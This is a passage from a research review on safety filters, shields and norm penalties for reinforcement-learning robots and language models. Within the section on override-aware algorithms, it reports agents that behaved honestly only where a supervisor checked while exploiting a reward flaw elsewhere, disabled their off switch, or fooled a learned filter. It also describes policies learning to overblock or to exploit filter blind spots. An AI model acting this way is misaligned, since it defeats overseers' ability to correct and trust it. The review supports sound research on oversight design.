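*Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty* (2020) develops the approach for groups of local shields, and *TEMPEST* (2021) is a software tool that computes such shields automatically. The two goals can conflict in practice. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) compares ways of choosing a replacement action in a simulated cruise control. Compared with picking a safe action at random, minimising interventions cut them by 15.3% but raised the driving cost by 3.7%, while minimising the driving cost lowered it by 5.3% but increased interventions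 by 29.1%.

Some norms concern a pattern instead of a single act. The hospital robot does nothing wrong by letting a doctor go ahead of a cleaner once, but the cleaners have a fair complaint if it always does so. In *Fairness Shields*, Cano, Henzinger and colleagues (2024) enforce this kind of rule on a series of decisions. In their example, a company hires speakers of two languages, and the sizes of the two groups must end up differing by no more than 10% of the team's size. That limit is hard, but each changed decision carries a penalty, which is low for borderline candidates and high for clearly good or bad ones. The shield meets the limit by changing the decisions with the lowest penalties. In their experiments, though, every change carried the same penalty.

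A later version intervenes more gradually. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026), in *Energy Shields for Fairness*, consider a website that should give each of two companies between 40% and 60% of its adverts. An ordinary shield does nothing until one company's share is about to pass 60%, then takes full control. When a decision favours the leading company, their shield reverses it with a probability that grows with the imbalance. With one of the functions they tested, this probability is 5% at a share of 52%, 27% at 55% and 72% at 60%. This keeps the share within bounds with high probability, but not with certainty.

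This response is graded by how often the shield acts. People don't mind a random choice between adverts, but if a filter let one tactless remark through and blocked an identical one a minute later, users would reasonably think it was broken.

### Steering an agent back to safety

Refusing an action is safe only if doing nothing is safe. If a language model is steering a car towards an obstacle, a guard that blocks its next command may cause a crash. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) therefore train ReGuard, a guard that replaces a dangerous action with one that leads back to safety.

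The filter uses a margin, a number that is positive while the system is safe and negative once it has failed, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. The value of an action is the smallest margin that would occur if the agent took that action and then did its best to stay safe. If the value is positive, the filter lets the action through. Otherwise, it replaces the action with the one that has the highest value.

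Suppose a shopping agent has a budget of $50 and can remove two more items before checkout. The cart contains items costing $30, $30, $25 and $5. If the agent removes the $5 item first, the lowest total it can reach is $55. That action has a value of −5 because it leaves the cart at least $5 over budget, so the guard removes a $30 item instead. A guard that checked only the next step would have allowed the $5 removal because it lowers the total.

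ReGuard is a small language model (Llama-3.2-1B) that learned these values by trial and error in simulators. In the driving test, it read a description of the car's position and the obstacles, then chose whether to turn left, turn right or go straight. Pandya and colleagues first let each guard make all the steering decisions.

| Guard | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
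| Same approach, given exact positions instead of text | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| Model trained on another model's safety verdicts | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |

GPT-5 had no special training for the task and is well behind current models, so the gap may now be smaller. ReGuard also overestimated its ability to recover, identifying only 56% of the actions from which it would fail.

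When the guards were used to filter other models' driving, a guard that could only stop had the lowest failure rate, because stopping ended the simulation before the crash. But it didn't increase the number of cars that arrived. Adding a separately trained recovery policy hardly helped, since the guard often detected the danger too late to avoid it. ReGuard learns detection and recovery together, so it intervenes while there is still time to recover.

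In the shopping test, ReGuard kept the cart within budget in seven of eight trials, the same as GPT-4o, while the untrained version of its model did so in five. In a third test, it gave spoken-style advice to a driver played by another language model. Safe arrivals rose from 44.9% to 64.2% with its advice, but it intervened at 62.1% of time steps, which a human driver might not tolerate. The researchers also gave it the correct action, so the test measured only how well it worded the advice.

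Recovery suits the many social situations in which a lapse has already happened and the robot needs a graceful way out. But the training needs a simulator that reliably detects failures, and nobody has a dependable measure of how close a remark is to hurting someone, though a simulator can calculate a distance or a bank balance. ReGuard also intervenes only when an action would lead to failure, so it wouldn't correct one that was only a bit rude.

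### Changing content for each reader

When people disagree about what is acceptable, any single response is wrong for some of them. *What If Moderation Didn't Mean Suppression?* (Rashed and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) presents DIY-MOD, a browser extension that avoids this problem by letting each person describe in their own words what they find distressing, then altering matching Reddit posts in that person's browser only.

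One participant in the interviews for DIY-MOD was recovering from an eating disorder and wanted to see photos of his friends at restaurants without seeing the food. A conventional filter would hide the whole photo. DIY-MOD can blur the food, replace it with something harmless or repaint it in an Impressionist style. For text, it can blur words, rewrite a passage or cover it with a warning. A language model picks the most promising changes, and the system generates them and keeps the one that scores best on safety, accuracy and appearance.

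Fifteen people used the extension for about an hour each, and many said they felt more in control. Twelve of them then compared pairs of altered posts, one with the system's first choice and one with a lower-ranked alternative. They preferred the first choice in 79.1% of text comparisons and 63% of image comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. For images, the system's first choice was therefore often not the one people preferred.

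Participants' reasons show why a filter needs more than one response. One woman wanted a random photo of an injured animal completely covered, but for a news story about a cruelty case she was following, she preferred a painted version that kept her informed. Blurring, a seemingly mild option, made some people more curious about what was underneath.

The studies were small and short, and the participants had chosen to use such a tool. Rashed and Jahanbakhsh also ask how people would feel about strangers reading altered versions of their posts. The approach can't settle disagreements about shared actions either, because a robot passing six people in a corridor can't take a different route for each of them the way a website can show each reader a different picture.

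### Silent and visible changes

DIY-MOD puts a badge on everything it changes, and readers can click to see the original. Participants considered the badges essential for telling real posts from altered ones. One said the badges helped her understand that her own settings were the cause even when the system made mistakes. Another disliked a seamless edit because it felt like something was being hidden. These are opinions from interviews, and the researchers did not compare the extension with a version that made its changes silently.

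A silent change could harm the patient who is reporting a stranger's insult. Suppose the filter replaces the quoted insult in her letter with "he was unpleasant to me". The letter still reads well, so she may send it without noticing that her evidence is gone. A refusal would have been more annoying but less harmful, because she would have known to write the letter herself. A notice such as "I removed a quoted insult", with a button to restore it, would let her fix this quickly.

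When users appeal by reversing a change, they also give the developer examples of false positives, which are otherwise hard to find because nobody complains about a change they haven't noticed. The developer should not treat every reversal as a filter mistake, though, because people who want to insult someone will reverse changes too.

Robots can give notice as well. If the hospital robot stops behind two nurses without explanation, they may think it has broken down. If it shows "waiting for you to finish", one of them can appeal immediately by saying "go ahead". A log is less useful to people nearby. Hajieghrary and colleagues' car controller records how far it breaks each rule ten times a second, so engineers can check its choices later, but a pedestrian sees only a car behaving strangely.

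Notices can also cause problems. A spoken one at night could wake a patient, and one that says "I can't discuss her diagnosis" reveals that there is a diagnosis. In the interviews for DIY-MOD, some people worried that a visible change would draw their attention to what they wanted to avoid. With weapons, a detailed explanation of why the filter fired would help an attacker get around it, so the assistant should say that it has refused but not which words triggered the refusal. Explaining a filter for manners carries little risk, and the user is often the best judge of whether the filter was wrong.

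## What a policy learns when a filter overrides its actions

A filter's response affects the people nearby and, if the policy is still learning, what the policy learns. Many robot policies are trained by reinforcement learning, in which the policy tries actions, receives a numerical reward and gradually shifts towards the actions that brought more reward. A filter complicates this because the robot may execute a different action from the one the policy proposed. The outcome depends on which of the two actions is credited with the reward, whether overrides are penalized, and whether the filter stays on after training.

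### Proposed and executed actions

Suppose the hospital robot's policy requests 1.0 m/s, the filter cuts this to 0.6 m/s, and the robot passes the nurse smoothly and earns a reward of 5. The training software can record the reward with either the requested speed of 1.0 m/s or the actual speed of 0.6 m/s.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends training the critic, which estimates how much reward each action leads to, on the actions the robot carried out rather than the ones the policy proposed. Otherwise the critic would assign outcomes to actions that the robot never carried out. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that a critic trained this way estimates the value of the policy and filter together, not the policy alone.

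Which action to record also depends on the learning algorithm, as *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) explains. Some algorithms can learn only from the current policy's own choices, so the software has to record the proposed action. Others can also learn from actions the current policy did not choose, so they can use either the proposed or the executed action. When they use the executed action, they in effect treat the filter as an expert to learn from.

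The textbook also describes three ways to combine a filter with training. Engineers can add the filter only at deployment, which is simple, but the policy may never learn the limits. They can filter actions during training, which makes exploration safer, but the policy may come to rely on the filter. Or they can filter actions during training and penalise corrections, so that the policy learns to propose acceptable actions itself.

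### A shortcut that the filter often blocks

A penalty can teach a policy too much caution. Suppose the hospital robot can reach a ward by a shortcut through a doorway, worth 10, or by a detour, worth 6. In 70% of deliveries, the filter's camera shows people talking in the doorway, and the filter replaces the shortcut with the detour. The policy can't predict when this will happen because it doesn't receive the camera image.

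If the software credits the proposed action, proposing the shortcut is worth

0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 6 = 7.2.

This is more than 6, so the policy keeps proposing the shortcut and the filter determines when to allow it. Penalizing each override lowers the value by 0.7 times the penalty.

| Penalty per override | Value of proposing the shortcut | Value of proposing the detour | What the policy learns to propose |
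|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.2 | 6 | Shortcut |
| 1 | 6.5 | 6 | Shortcut |
| 3 | 5.1 | 6 | Detour |

The policy stops proposing the shortcut once the penalty exceeds about 1.7. With a penalty of 3, it avoids the shortcut even in the 30% of deliveries where the filter would have allowed it. This learned overblocking lowers the average value of a delivery from 7.2 to 6. If the policy also received the camera image, it could learn to propose the shortcut only when the doorway was empty, and the same penalty would do no harm.

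If the software credits the executed action instead, the shortcut appears to be worth 10, because its value is based only on the deliveries in which the robot took it. The policy therefore keeps proposing the shortcut. Penalizing overrides can strengthen this preference, because the robot took the detour in the overridden deliveries and the software subtracts the penalty from the detour's value.

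### Which algorithms take overrides into account

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, give the general theory. They start from a Markov decision process, the same kind of model that shields use, and add a function

P_A(a | π, s),

the probability that the agent executes action *a* in state *s* when its policy is π. If the robot always proposes the shortcut, P_A is 0.3 for the shortcut and 0.7 for the detour. The function can depend on the whole policy, so it also covers a supervisor who checks how the policy would behave in other situations before letting it act. They call the result a modified-action Markov decision process.

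In this setting the algorithm learns from executed actions. Several common algorithms estimate the value Q of an action by moving it towards

R + γ · Q(s′, a′),

where R is the immediate reward, γ is a discount on later rewards, s′ is the next state and a′ is an action there. The algorithms differ in which a′ they use.

| Algorithm | Next action a′ in the estimate | Response to overrides |
|---|---|---|
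| Q-learning | The one with the highest estimated value | Ignores them |
| Virtual Sarsa | One drawn from the policy | Ignores them |
| Empirical Sarsa | The one the agent really executed | Takes later overrides into account, but not one at the current step |
| Evolution strategies | None, because they compare the total reward of whole policies | Take all of them into account |

Suppose the robot can choose another corridor worth 8 before it gets near the doorway. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa estimate that the route to the doorway is worth 10, so they choose it and earn an average of 7.2. Empirical Sarsa uses the executed actions, so it correctly estimates the doorway route at 7.2 and takes the other corridor. Evolution strategies do the same.

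Ignoring overrides lowers the agent's reward here, but it can make the agent easier to supervise. An algorithm that takes overrides into account has an incentive to avoid them, for example by steering towards places where the supervisor intervenes less. Langlois and Everitt cite an earlier experiment in which an agent learned to produce inputs that fooled a learned filter.

In their own main test, an agent chose whether to do a task in simulation or for real, and whether to do it honestly or exploit a flaw in the reward. Honest work earned 0 points in simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting the flaw earned one point more in each case. Before a real task, a supervisor simulated the policy. If the policy exploited the flaw in the simulation, the supervisor aborted the real task, with a 3-point penalty. The environment reversed the agent's choice between simulation and reality 10% of the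 time. The average rewards below follow from these numbers.

| Algorithm | Task chosen | Behaviour in simulation | Behaviour in reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and virtual Sarsa | Real | Exploits | Tries to exploit, but the supervisor aborts | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulated | Exploits | Tries to exploit, but the supervisor aborts | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Real | Honest | Exploits | 2.7 |
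| An honest policy, for comparison | Real | Honest | Honest | 1.8 |

Each algorithm learned the same behaviour in all 100 training runs. Evolution strategies earned the most reward by behaving well only where the supervisor was checking. Langlois and Everitt argue that the agents with the worst score may be preferable, because their failures make the flaw in the reward obvious.

In two further tests, the agents that ignored overrides left their off switch alone, as intended, but drank whisky that made their later moves erratic. The agents that took overrides into account avoided the whisky but disabled the off switch. With Q-learning, a designer can get the intended behavior in both tests by recording the executed action when a supervisor intervenes and the proposed action when the whisky interferes. Recording the proposed action treats the whisky's effect as part of the environment, so the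 agent learns to avoid it. The convergence proofs cover only algorithms that store a separate value for every state and action, so they don't apply to the neural networks in the experiments that follow.

### Taking the shield away

An agent that has never made a dangerous move may not have learned that the move is dangerous. Könighofer and colleagues demonstrated this in their 2022 paper with a two-player version of Snake, in which a player wins by eating all its apples first or by making the other snake crash. They trained one agent without a shield and three with shields that blocked risky turns. Two of the shields were strict and blocked any turn with more than a 1% risk of a crash, while the lenient one blocked only turns with a risk above 50%. Two of the three shielded agents also lost 100 points for each blocked action. Each agent then played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with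 the strict one.

| Training | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Strict shield, no penalty | 698 | 906 |
| Strict shield with penalty | 776 | 919 |
| Lenient shield with penalty | 741 | 925 |

The shielded agents had earned more reward during training, but they did worse without the shield. Even the more effective penalty recovered less than half of the lost wins. The researchers suggest that the agents had trouble learning from that penalty because it punished a turn that might lead to a crash several moves later, whereas the unshielded agent experienced the crash itself. With the shield on, the four agents' results were close enough that the differences could be due to chance.

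In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) trained agents on six grid tasks, such as reaching an exit without stepping on a trap, with incomplete information about their surroundings. After the first 1,000 of 5,000 training episodes, the researchers either switched the shield off at once or applied it with a probability that fell gradually from 1 to 0. With the gradual method, the agent began to experience the consequences of forbidden actions while the shield still prevented most of those actions. An agent could commit at most one violation per episode, and the table averages total violations across the six tasks.

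| Shield | Violations during training | Violations after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Faded out | 27 | 5 |
| Kept on | 0 | 0 |

Unlike in Snake, the agent trained without a shield did worst here, probably because most of these tasks gave a reward only at the end, and unshielded agents rarely got far enough to learn from it. In the task with the traps, an agent moving at random crashed after about 12 steps without a shield, but with one it survived and found the exit after about 47.

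Carr and colleagues recommend fading for shields that are too cautious, where some forbidden outcomes are unfortunate rather than dangerous. Many rules of manners fit this description. A few dozen minor discourtesies during training might be acceptable, but the same number of collisions would not be.

### Penalising the size of the correction

If the filter stays on at deployment, the policy needs to work well only with the filter on. Even so, a policy trained without the filter may keep choosing actions that would cross a limit while the filter keeps correcting them, which produces jerky movement that engineers call chattering.

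Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tested three changes to training on a simulated drone that had to fly a figure of eight. The permitted area was 5% smaller than the figure, so a drone that followed the path exactly would leave it. They filtered every action during training, started each flight in a state from which the filter could keep the drone safe, and deducted a penalty proportional to the square of the filter's correction. The maximum score was 250, and the scores below don't include the penalties.

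| Training | Score with the filter | Score without the filter |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| All three changes, penalty weight 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| All three changes, penalty weight 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| All three changes, penalty weight 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| All three changes, penalty weight 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

With a weight of 0.1 or 1, the policy flew well only while the filter corrected it. With a weight of 10, it did equally well on average without the filter, though its results varied widely. With a weight of 100, it was so cautious that it scored hardly better under the filter than the policy trained without one. All the policies broke the limits at least sometimes without the filter.

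Training with the filter improved the final score modestly. A policy trained without it, but with a well-chosen penalty for breaking the limits, scored 210.3 when run with the filter, 2% below the best result. The filter's larger benefit came during training, when it cut the share of time steps with a violation from 82.8% to about 0.2%, though each training step took about five times as long.

A penalty that grows with the size of the correction lets the policy learn how far its request was from what the filter allows. In the earlier example, the robot is 1.6 m from a person and the barrier function limits it to 0.6 m/s. Requests for 0.7, 1.0 and 2.0 m/s all lead to the same movement and the same reward, so the policy can't learn that the first was nearly right. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this action aliasing. A fixed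 penalty for every override doesn't help, because it would be the same for all three requests. A penalty equal to the squared correction would be 0.01, 0.16 and 1.96, so the policy can learn to request lower speeds.

Markgraf and colleagues also compare two ways of building a filter into training. Engineers can treat the filter as part of the environment or make it the last step of the policy. The second design lets the learning algorithm calculate how a change in the request would change the movement, but aliasing directly hinders learning. Lowering the request from 1.0 to 0.9 m/s leaves the speed at 0.6 m/s, so the calculation shows no effect and gives the algorithm no basis for changing the policy.

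Under mild assumptions, both designs have the same best achievable reward. In experiments, aliasing did more damage in the second design, but with a suitable penalty it could match or beat the first. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) uses the second design and adds a training term that pulls the policy's proposals towards the filtered actions.

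### When filtering costs nothing

In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (October 2025), Oh, Nguyen and colleagues proved that filtering during training doesn't have to limit how good a policy can become, though engineers have often assumed that it does. Their theorem concerns a perfect filter, which blocks every action that could eventually make a failure unavoidable and leaves all other actions unchanged.

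The proof starts with the best policy among those that never risk a failure. A perfect filter never changes this policy's actions, so the policy earns just as much with the filter as without it. No other policy can earn more under the filter, because the filter keeps the robot's behaviour safe whatever that policy proposes, and the first policy is already the best safe one. An algorithm that finds the best policy in the filtered environment has therefore also found the best safe behaviour, as long as the same filter remains in place. The algorithm needs no penalty and no information about how the filter works.

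The theorem assumes that every training episode starts in a safe state, that rewards are bounded, and that neither the environment nor the filter changes over time. The filter must also be as permissive as safety allows, and Oh and colleagues warn that an overly restrictive one may reduce performance. The theorem covers how good the policy can eventually become, but not how long that takes.

The approach was tested on a simulated car with two tasks. The filters relied on neural networks, so they only approximated a perfect filter. One version, which checked each action by simulating what would happen next, had no violations in five training runs per task. The final scores matched or exceeded those of agents trained without a filter. *FAITH* (2026) applies the same principle to more complex robots, including humanoids. It attributes the outcome of the filtered action to the action the policy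 proposed, and leaves safety out of the task reward.

### Learning to work with the filter

The theorem requires the same filter in training and in use. *Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, September 2026) shows how much this matters in a contest between two four-legged robots. Each robot tries to reach the other's end of a small field first, and loses immediately if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision.

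The researchers trained a filter, then trained policies with it in place. They compared these policies with four that had learned safety in other ways, such as through penalties, and then added the same filter to those four. The table shows win rates against the other policies for the ordinary contest and for a version in which one robot attacks and the other defends.

| Training method | Ordinary contest | Ordinary contest, filter added later | Attack and defence | Attack and defence, filter added later |
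|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the filter | 76.5% | – | 77.5% | – |
| Episode ends at a violation | 56.0% | 51.3% | 68.1% | 46.0% |
| Penalty for violations | 52.8% | 53.5% | 51.4% | 41.6% |
| Limit on violations (CPO) | 37.6% | 40.5% | 22.3% | 30.6% |
| Limit on violations (Lagrangian) | 37.2% | 44.6% | 63.0% | 49.5% |

Wu and colleagues emphasise that adding the filter after training changed win rates by at most 7.4 percentage points, but that figure covers only the ordinary contest. In the attack-and-defence version, the filter lowered the win rate of the strongest competing policy by 22.1 points. It made all four policies safer in the ordinary contest and three of the four safer in attack and defence. The researchers explain that the filter often interrupted these policies because they kept proposing unsafe actions. The policy trained with the filter had learned tactics that avoided unnecessary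 interruptions, even though it was not penalised for overrides.

In hardware tests against a human, the filter-trained robot achieved its goal in seven of ten rounds as attacker and seven of ten as defender. The next best robot managed five and six, so the difference may be due to chance. The theory behind the method again assumes perfect filters, and the researchers leave guarantees for imperfect ones as an open question.

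### When the filter misreads the situation

A perfect filter may not exist for a social norm. Heck and colleagues proved that if a rule allows a certain rate of violations, some environments have no filter that both respects the limit and never interferes unnecessarily. Oh and colleagues' theorem also assumes that the policy and the filter receive the same description of the situation. However, a robot's filter may use a vision-language model to look for conversations while the robot's policy receives only distance readings.

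A filter's mistakes can change what the policy learns. In the shortcut example, suppose people are talking in the doorway in 50% of deliveries, and in another 20% the filter mistakes silent bystanders for a conversation. The policy can't distinguish these cases, so it learns as if people were talking there in 70% of deliveries.

| Filter | Deliveries overridden | Value of proposing the shortcut, no penalty | Value with a penalty of 3 |
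|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 50% | 8.0 | 6.5 |
| With false alarms | 70% | 7.2 | 5.1 |

The loss from false alarms is 0.8 per delivery without a penalty, however well the policy learns, and much larger with a penalty of 3. With that penalty, the robot would keep proposing the shortcut under the accurate filter, because doing so yields 6.5 and the detour yields only 6, but it gives up the shortcut under the inaccurate one. False alarms in 20% of deliveries therefore stop the robot from using the doorway in the 50% where this was acceptable.

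This mistake is also hard to notice. Once the policy stops proposing the shortcut, the override rate falls from 70% to zero, and engineers who use that rate as a sign of progress would think training had gone perfectly. Fixing the filter afterwards may not help, because the policy can't learn that the shortcut is now allowed unless it occasionally tries it again.

By contrast, a policy can learn to commit violations that the filter misses. If the filter doesn't recognise sign language as conversation, the robot will earn the full 10 points whenever it passes between two people who are signing. If the policy can tell these cases from the ones the filter catches, it will learn that interrupting people who are signing is the best choice.

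Fading the filter out would not correct either problem by itself. It worked for Carr and colleagues because the environment penalised violations once the shield stopped blocking them, for example by deducting 1,000 points for stepping on a trap. Könighofer and colleagues point out that an agent can learn a safe policy only if its rewards reflect all the relevant constraints. A robot that interrupts a conversation loses no points unless somebody notices and records the interruption. Without such feedback, the policy would learn during the fade-out that interrupting saves time.

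None of these experiments measured what a policy learns from a filter that misjudges a social situation. The closest evidence is in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026), which studied a supervisor whose only control was an emergency stop. The policy received −1 for each stop and no other reward. In one test, the supervisor stopped a simulated lunar lander whenever it descended too fast near the ground. An existing method taught the lander to avoid the stops by staying away from the ground. A delivery robot that learned only from complaints could similarly learn to stay in its charging station.

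Pronovost and colleagues addressed this by also keeping the new policy close to an earlier, partly competent landing policy. Their lander learned to land without triggering the stop. Their method still did better than the existing one when they made the supervisor raise false alarms and miss interventions at random.

The supervisor in these tests was a program that made random mistakes. A filter that misjudges context is more likely to make the same mistake repeatedly for a particular kind of person or situation, and more training data would only reinforce the policy's error. Researchers could measure the effect on manners by having people label a filter's mistakes, training one policy with that filter and another with a corrected version, and comparing how often each avoids behaviour that the labellers considered acceptable.

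## What a policy learns when the filter's verdict becomes its training signal

Developers can also use a rule or classifier to train the policy instead of blocking its actions. They can subtract a penalty whenever the policy breaks the rule, reward the replies that a classifier rates highly, or delete the training examples it flags. The aim is for the policy to follow the norm without a runtime check. This is sanctioning rather than regimentation, because the hospital robot can still interrupt a conversation, and it will learn to do so when the delivery is worth more than the penalty. The main risk is that the policy also learns the mistakes of the rule or classifier, which are harder to find in a neural network than in a log of blocked actions.

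### Normative restraining bolts

*Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) introduced the normative restraining bolt, one of the most developed methods for agents. For each norm, the designer writes a temporal-logic formula that describes a violation. Software then turns the formula into an automaton, a simple machine that moves between a few states based on what happens at each step.

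Take the norm that the hospital robot must announce itself after entering a room and before reaching the bed. The automaton starts in an idle state and moves to a "duty pending" state when the robot enters. An announcement returns it to idle. If the robot reaches the bed first, the automaton registers a violation, and the reward for that step becomes

R′ = R − (r₁ + r₂ + …),

where R is the ordinary reward for the task and each r is the penalty for a norm that the robot has just violated.

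The policy also receives the state of every automaton as input, so it can distinguish approaching the bed after an announcement from approaching it without one, even if the sensor readings are identical. Unlike a shield, the method needs no model of the environment.

The automaton resets after a violation of this kind of norm. Otherwise it would stay in its violation state and subtract the penalty at every later step, whatever the robot did, so the robot would have no reason to avoid a second violation.

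### Why rewarding compliance fails

The original restraining bolt, from 2019, rewarded an agent for satisfying a formula. With a conditional norm such as "if it is night, be quiet", a robot would collect the reward at every daytime step, even in its charging station, because the formula is true whenever it is not night. Robohub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025) gives the example of a car that must stop if there are pedestrians at a crossing. If the car is rewarded for obeying this rule, it also earns the reward whenever there are no pedestrians, so it may learn to prolong its journey.

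Neufeld and colleagues describe a case in which no reward for compliance is the right size. In a small version of their Merchant game, a merchant stands in a dangerous area with a rock and a tree ahead. Collecting a resource earns 50 points and selling it earns 100, but a norm forbids taking wood. The merchant earns an extra reward r for each step on which it doesn't break the norm.

| Choice | Points from the task | Steps that earn r |
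|---|---|---|
| Obey: sell only the ore | 50, then 100 | 10 |
| Disobey: sell ore and wood | 50 twice, then 200 | 9 |
| Dawdle: keep failing to escape from the dangerous area | −50 at the end | 15 |

Each step of delay reduces the value of a reward by 10%. Obeying is better than disobeying only if r is above 103.1, and better than dawdling only if r is below 60.0, so no value of r meets both conditions. A different discount might allow one that does, but the designer may already have tuned the discount for the main task.

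If the merchant is instead penalized for taking wood, it gains nothing by dawdling, and obeying is the best of the three choices whenever the penalty is above 103.1.

### Exceptions and apologies

A restraining bolt handles an exception by cancelling the penalty with an equal reward. In another test, the merchant lost 100 points for taking wood but got them back if it wasn't already carrying any. It took only one piece. A designer can add such an exception without rewriting the original rule.

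Refunds can add up, though. Suppose the hospital robot's penalty for noise at night is 100, and an emergency and a patient's question each refund 100. A robot that answers a question during an emergency then gets a net reward of 100, so it has an incentive to make noise. The designer has to define the exceptions so that only one refund applies at a time.

Violating a contrary-to-duty obligation, such as the obligation to apologise after interrupting, carries its own penalty. If the penalty is 5 for interrupting and 120 for failing to apologise afterwards, the total is 0 for waiting, 5 for interrupting with an apology, and 125 for interrupting without one. These totals rank the three behaviours correctly, which a single temporal-logic formula could not do.

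Neufeld and colleagues used the same two penalties for their pacifist merchant, 5 for entering a dangerous area and 120 for not handing over its goods when bandits attacked. The merchant learned to behave as it had under the normative supervisor, even though nothing checked its actions at run time.

### Calculating the penalties

The researchers had found these penalties by trial and error. In *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (2025), they presented a method for calculating penalties from a ranking of the norms. The algorithm first finds the policies that would be best under some combination of penalties. From these it picks the policy that best respects the ranking, then works out the smallest penalties that would make an agent prefer it. The researchers proved that an agent that learns the best policy under these penalties will violate the top norm as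 little as possible, then the second norm as little as the first allows, and so on. (The count gives less weight to later violations.)

| Violation | Penalty set by hand | Smallest sufficient penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Entering a dangerous area | 5 | 2.9 |
| Keeping the goods during an attack | 120 | 67.7 |
| Taking wood | 100 | 88.1 |

In another test, the merchant had to reach the market before sunset, and this norm ranked above staying out of dangerous areas. The calculated penalties were 15.5 for arriving late and 57.5 for entering a dangerous area. The more important norm got the smaller penalty, probably because the merchant already had a good reason to go to the market. A penalty only has to outweigh what the agent would gain from a violation. Designers therefore can't simply turn Malle's scale, which runs from "frowned upon" to "forbidden", into penalties of increasing size.

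The method also lets users switch a norm on or off without retraining, because the agent learns a separate value estimate for each one. When permission to take wood came into force after 15 steps, the merchant passed the first tree and took wood from the second. However, the calculation for the two conflicting norms on this small map took about two and a half hours and up to 256 GB of memory, and the computation required can grow exponentially with the number of situations.

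### Restraining bolts in Pac-Man

That calculation would be infeasible for Pac-Man. In *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (2026), Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler therefore combined restraining bolts with neural networks and searched for good penalties instead. For each set of norms, they tried 100 combinations of penalties between 50 and 5,000, trained five policies with each combination, and scored the results.

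The table shows three sets of norms that don't conflict. For each set, the researchers used whichever learning algorithm, DQN or PPO, had worked better in preliminary tests. Without penalties, the agents won 84% to 85% of their games.

| Norm | Violations per game without penalties | Violations per game with penalties | Games won with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eat no ghosts | 3.71 | 0.009 | 93% |
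| Eat no orange ghosts (blue ones allowed) | 1.85 | 0.053 | 90% |
| Eat a ghost before scoring 100 points | 0.73 | 0.056 | 83% |

The agent that avoided all ghosts won more often than before, perhaps because chasing ghosts is risky. Its average score fell from 1,490 to 869, mostly because it gave up the 200 points each ghost is worth. The normative supervisor had let through slightly more violations per game than this agent committed, even in a larger maze, where ghosts are easier to avoid. But a supervisor can apply a new norm to a finished policy immediately, whereas each of these policies needed millions of steps of training.

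The researchers then combined the first and third norms, giving priority to eating a ghost early. The ideal agent eats exactly one ghost per game. With PPO, the agent ate an average of 1.03 and missed the deadline in 3.6% of games. With DQN, it missed the deadline in 41% of games and won only 18%. When the researchers added a contrary-to-duty obligation to stand still for a turn after eating a ghost, the PPO agent violated it only about three times in 1,000 games.

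All these agents received a description of the game, including the ghosts' positions. Agents that learned from images could also follow single norms but failed when norms conflicted. The penalty for missing the deadline arrives long after the decisions that caused it, which makes the connection hard to learn.

In every test, the game reported whether Pac-Man had eaten a ghost and what colour the ghost was. A hospital robot would need a detector for interruptions, and Neufeld and colleagues warn that a noisy detector would lead to undeserved penalties and missed violations.

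### When the top norm crowds out the rest

The Pac-Man researchers also gave up the strict ranking of the 2025 method. To explain why, they use the example of a self-driving car whose top norm is to avoid collisions. Any trip carries some risk of a collision, while staying in the garage carries none. Under a strict ranking, no benefit to a lower norm or to the passenger can justify even a tiny increase in that risk, so the car never leaves the garage.

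Their alternative gives each norm a compliance score from 0 to 1 and multiplies it by a power of a number b. With two norms, the top norm's score is multiplied by b² and the lower one's by b. Suppose policy A scores 0.99 on the top norm and 0.90 on the lower one, while policy B scores 1.00 and 0.30. If the two policies do equally well at the task, the totals are as follows.

| b | Policy A | Policy B | Preferred |
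|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99 + 9 = 108 | 100 + 3 = 103 | A |
| 100 | 9,900 + 90 = 9,990 | 10,000 + 30 = 10,030 | B |

A large b approaches a strict ranking, which gives up most of the compliance with the lower norm to gain one hundredth more on the top one. In Pac-Man, when eating a ghost early ranked above sparing the orange ones, raising b improved compliance with the first norm marginally and made compliance with the second much worse. The experiments used b = 10.

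If a hospital robot had to minimise its chance of touching anyone before it could consider any other goal, it would also stay in its charging station. A fixed limit, such as the 0.5 m barrier in the earlier example, avoids this because the robot can satisfy it fully and still move.

### How toxicity classifiers narrowed language models

With language models, the verdict usually comes from a classifier trained on people's labels, and the classifier's biases can pass to the model, as two studies found in 2021. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) tested four ways to make GPT-2, an early language model, less toxic: training it further on non-toxic text, steering its choice of words by two different methods, and generating ten continuations and keeping the least toxic.

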